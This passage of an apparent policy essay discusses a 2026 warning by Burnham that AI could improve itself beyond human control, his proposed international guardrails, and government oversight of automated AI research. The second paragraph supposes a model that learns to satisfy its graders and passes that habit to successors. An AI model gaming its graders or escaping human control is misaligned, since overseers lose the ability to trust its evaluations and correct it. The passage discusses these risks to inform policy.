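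Burnham gave a different reason for alarm. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could build and improve itself without human control. This is closer to Bostrom's intelligence explosion than to anything in Russell's Reith Lectures. Burnham may have drawn on recent events rather than on Bostrom, since he had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and AI was already doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies. He called for four international guardrails. The first is that "AI does what we want" and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.

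A government that fears AI improving itself will want to know how much AI research is automated, and may want to slow it down. One that fears that models are trained on bad rewards will also ask how companies grade their models and what the grades leave out. The two dangers could combine, because a model that has learned to satisfy its graders might pass that habit on to the successors it helps train. Burnham promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Donald Trump had already told the UN in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.
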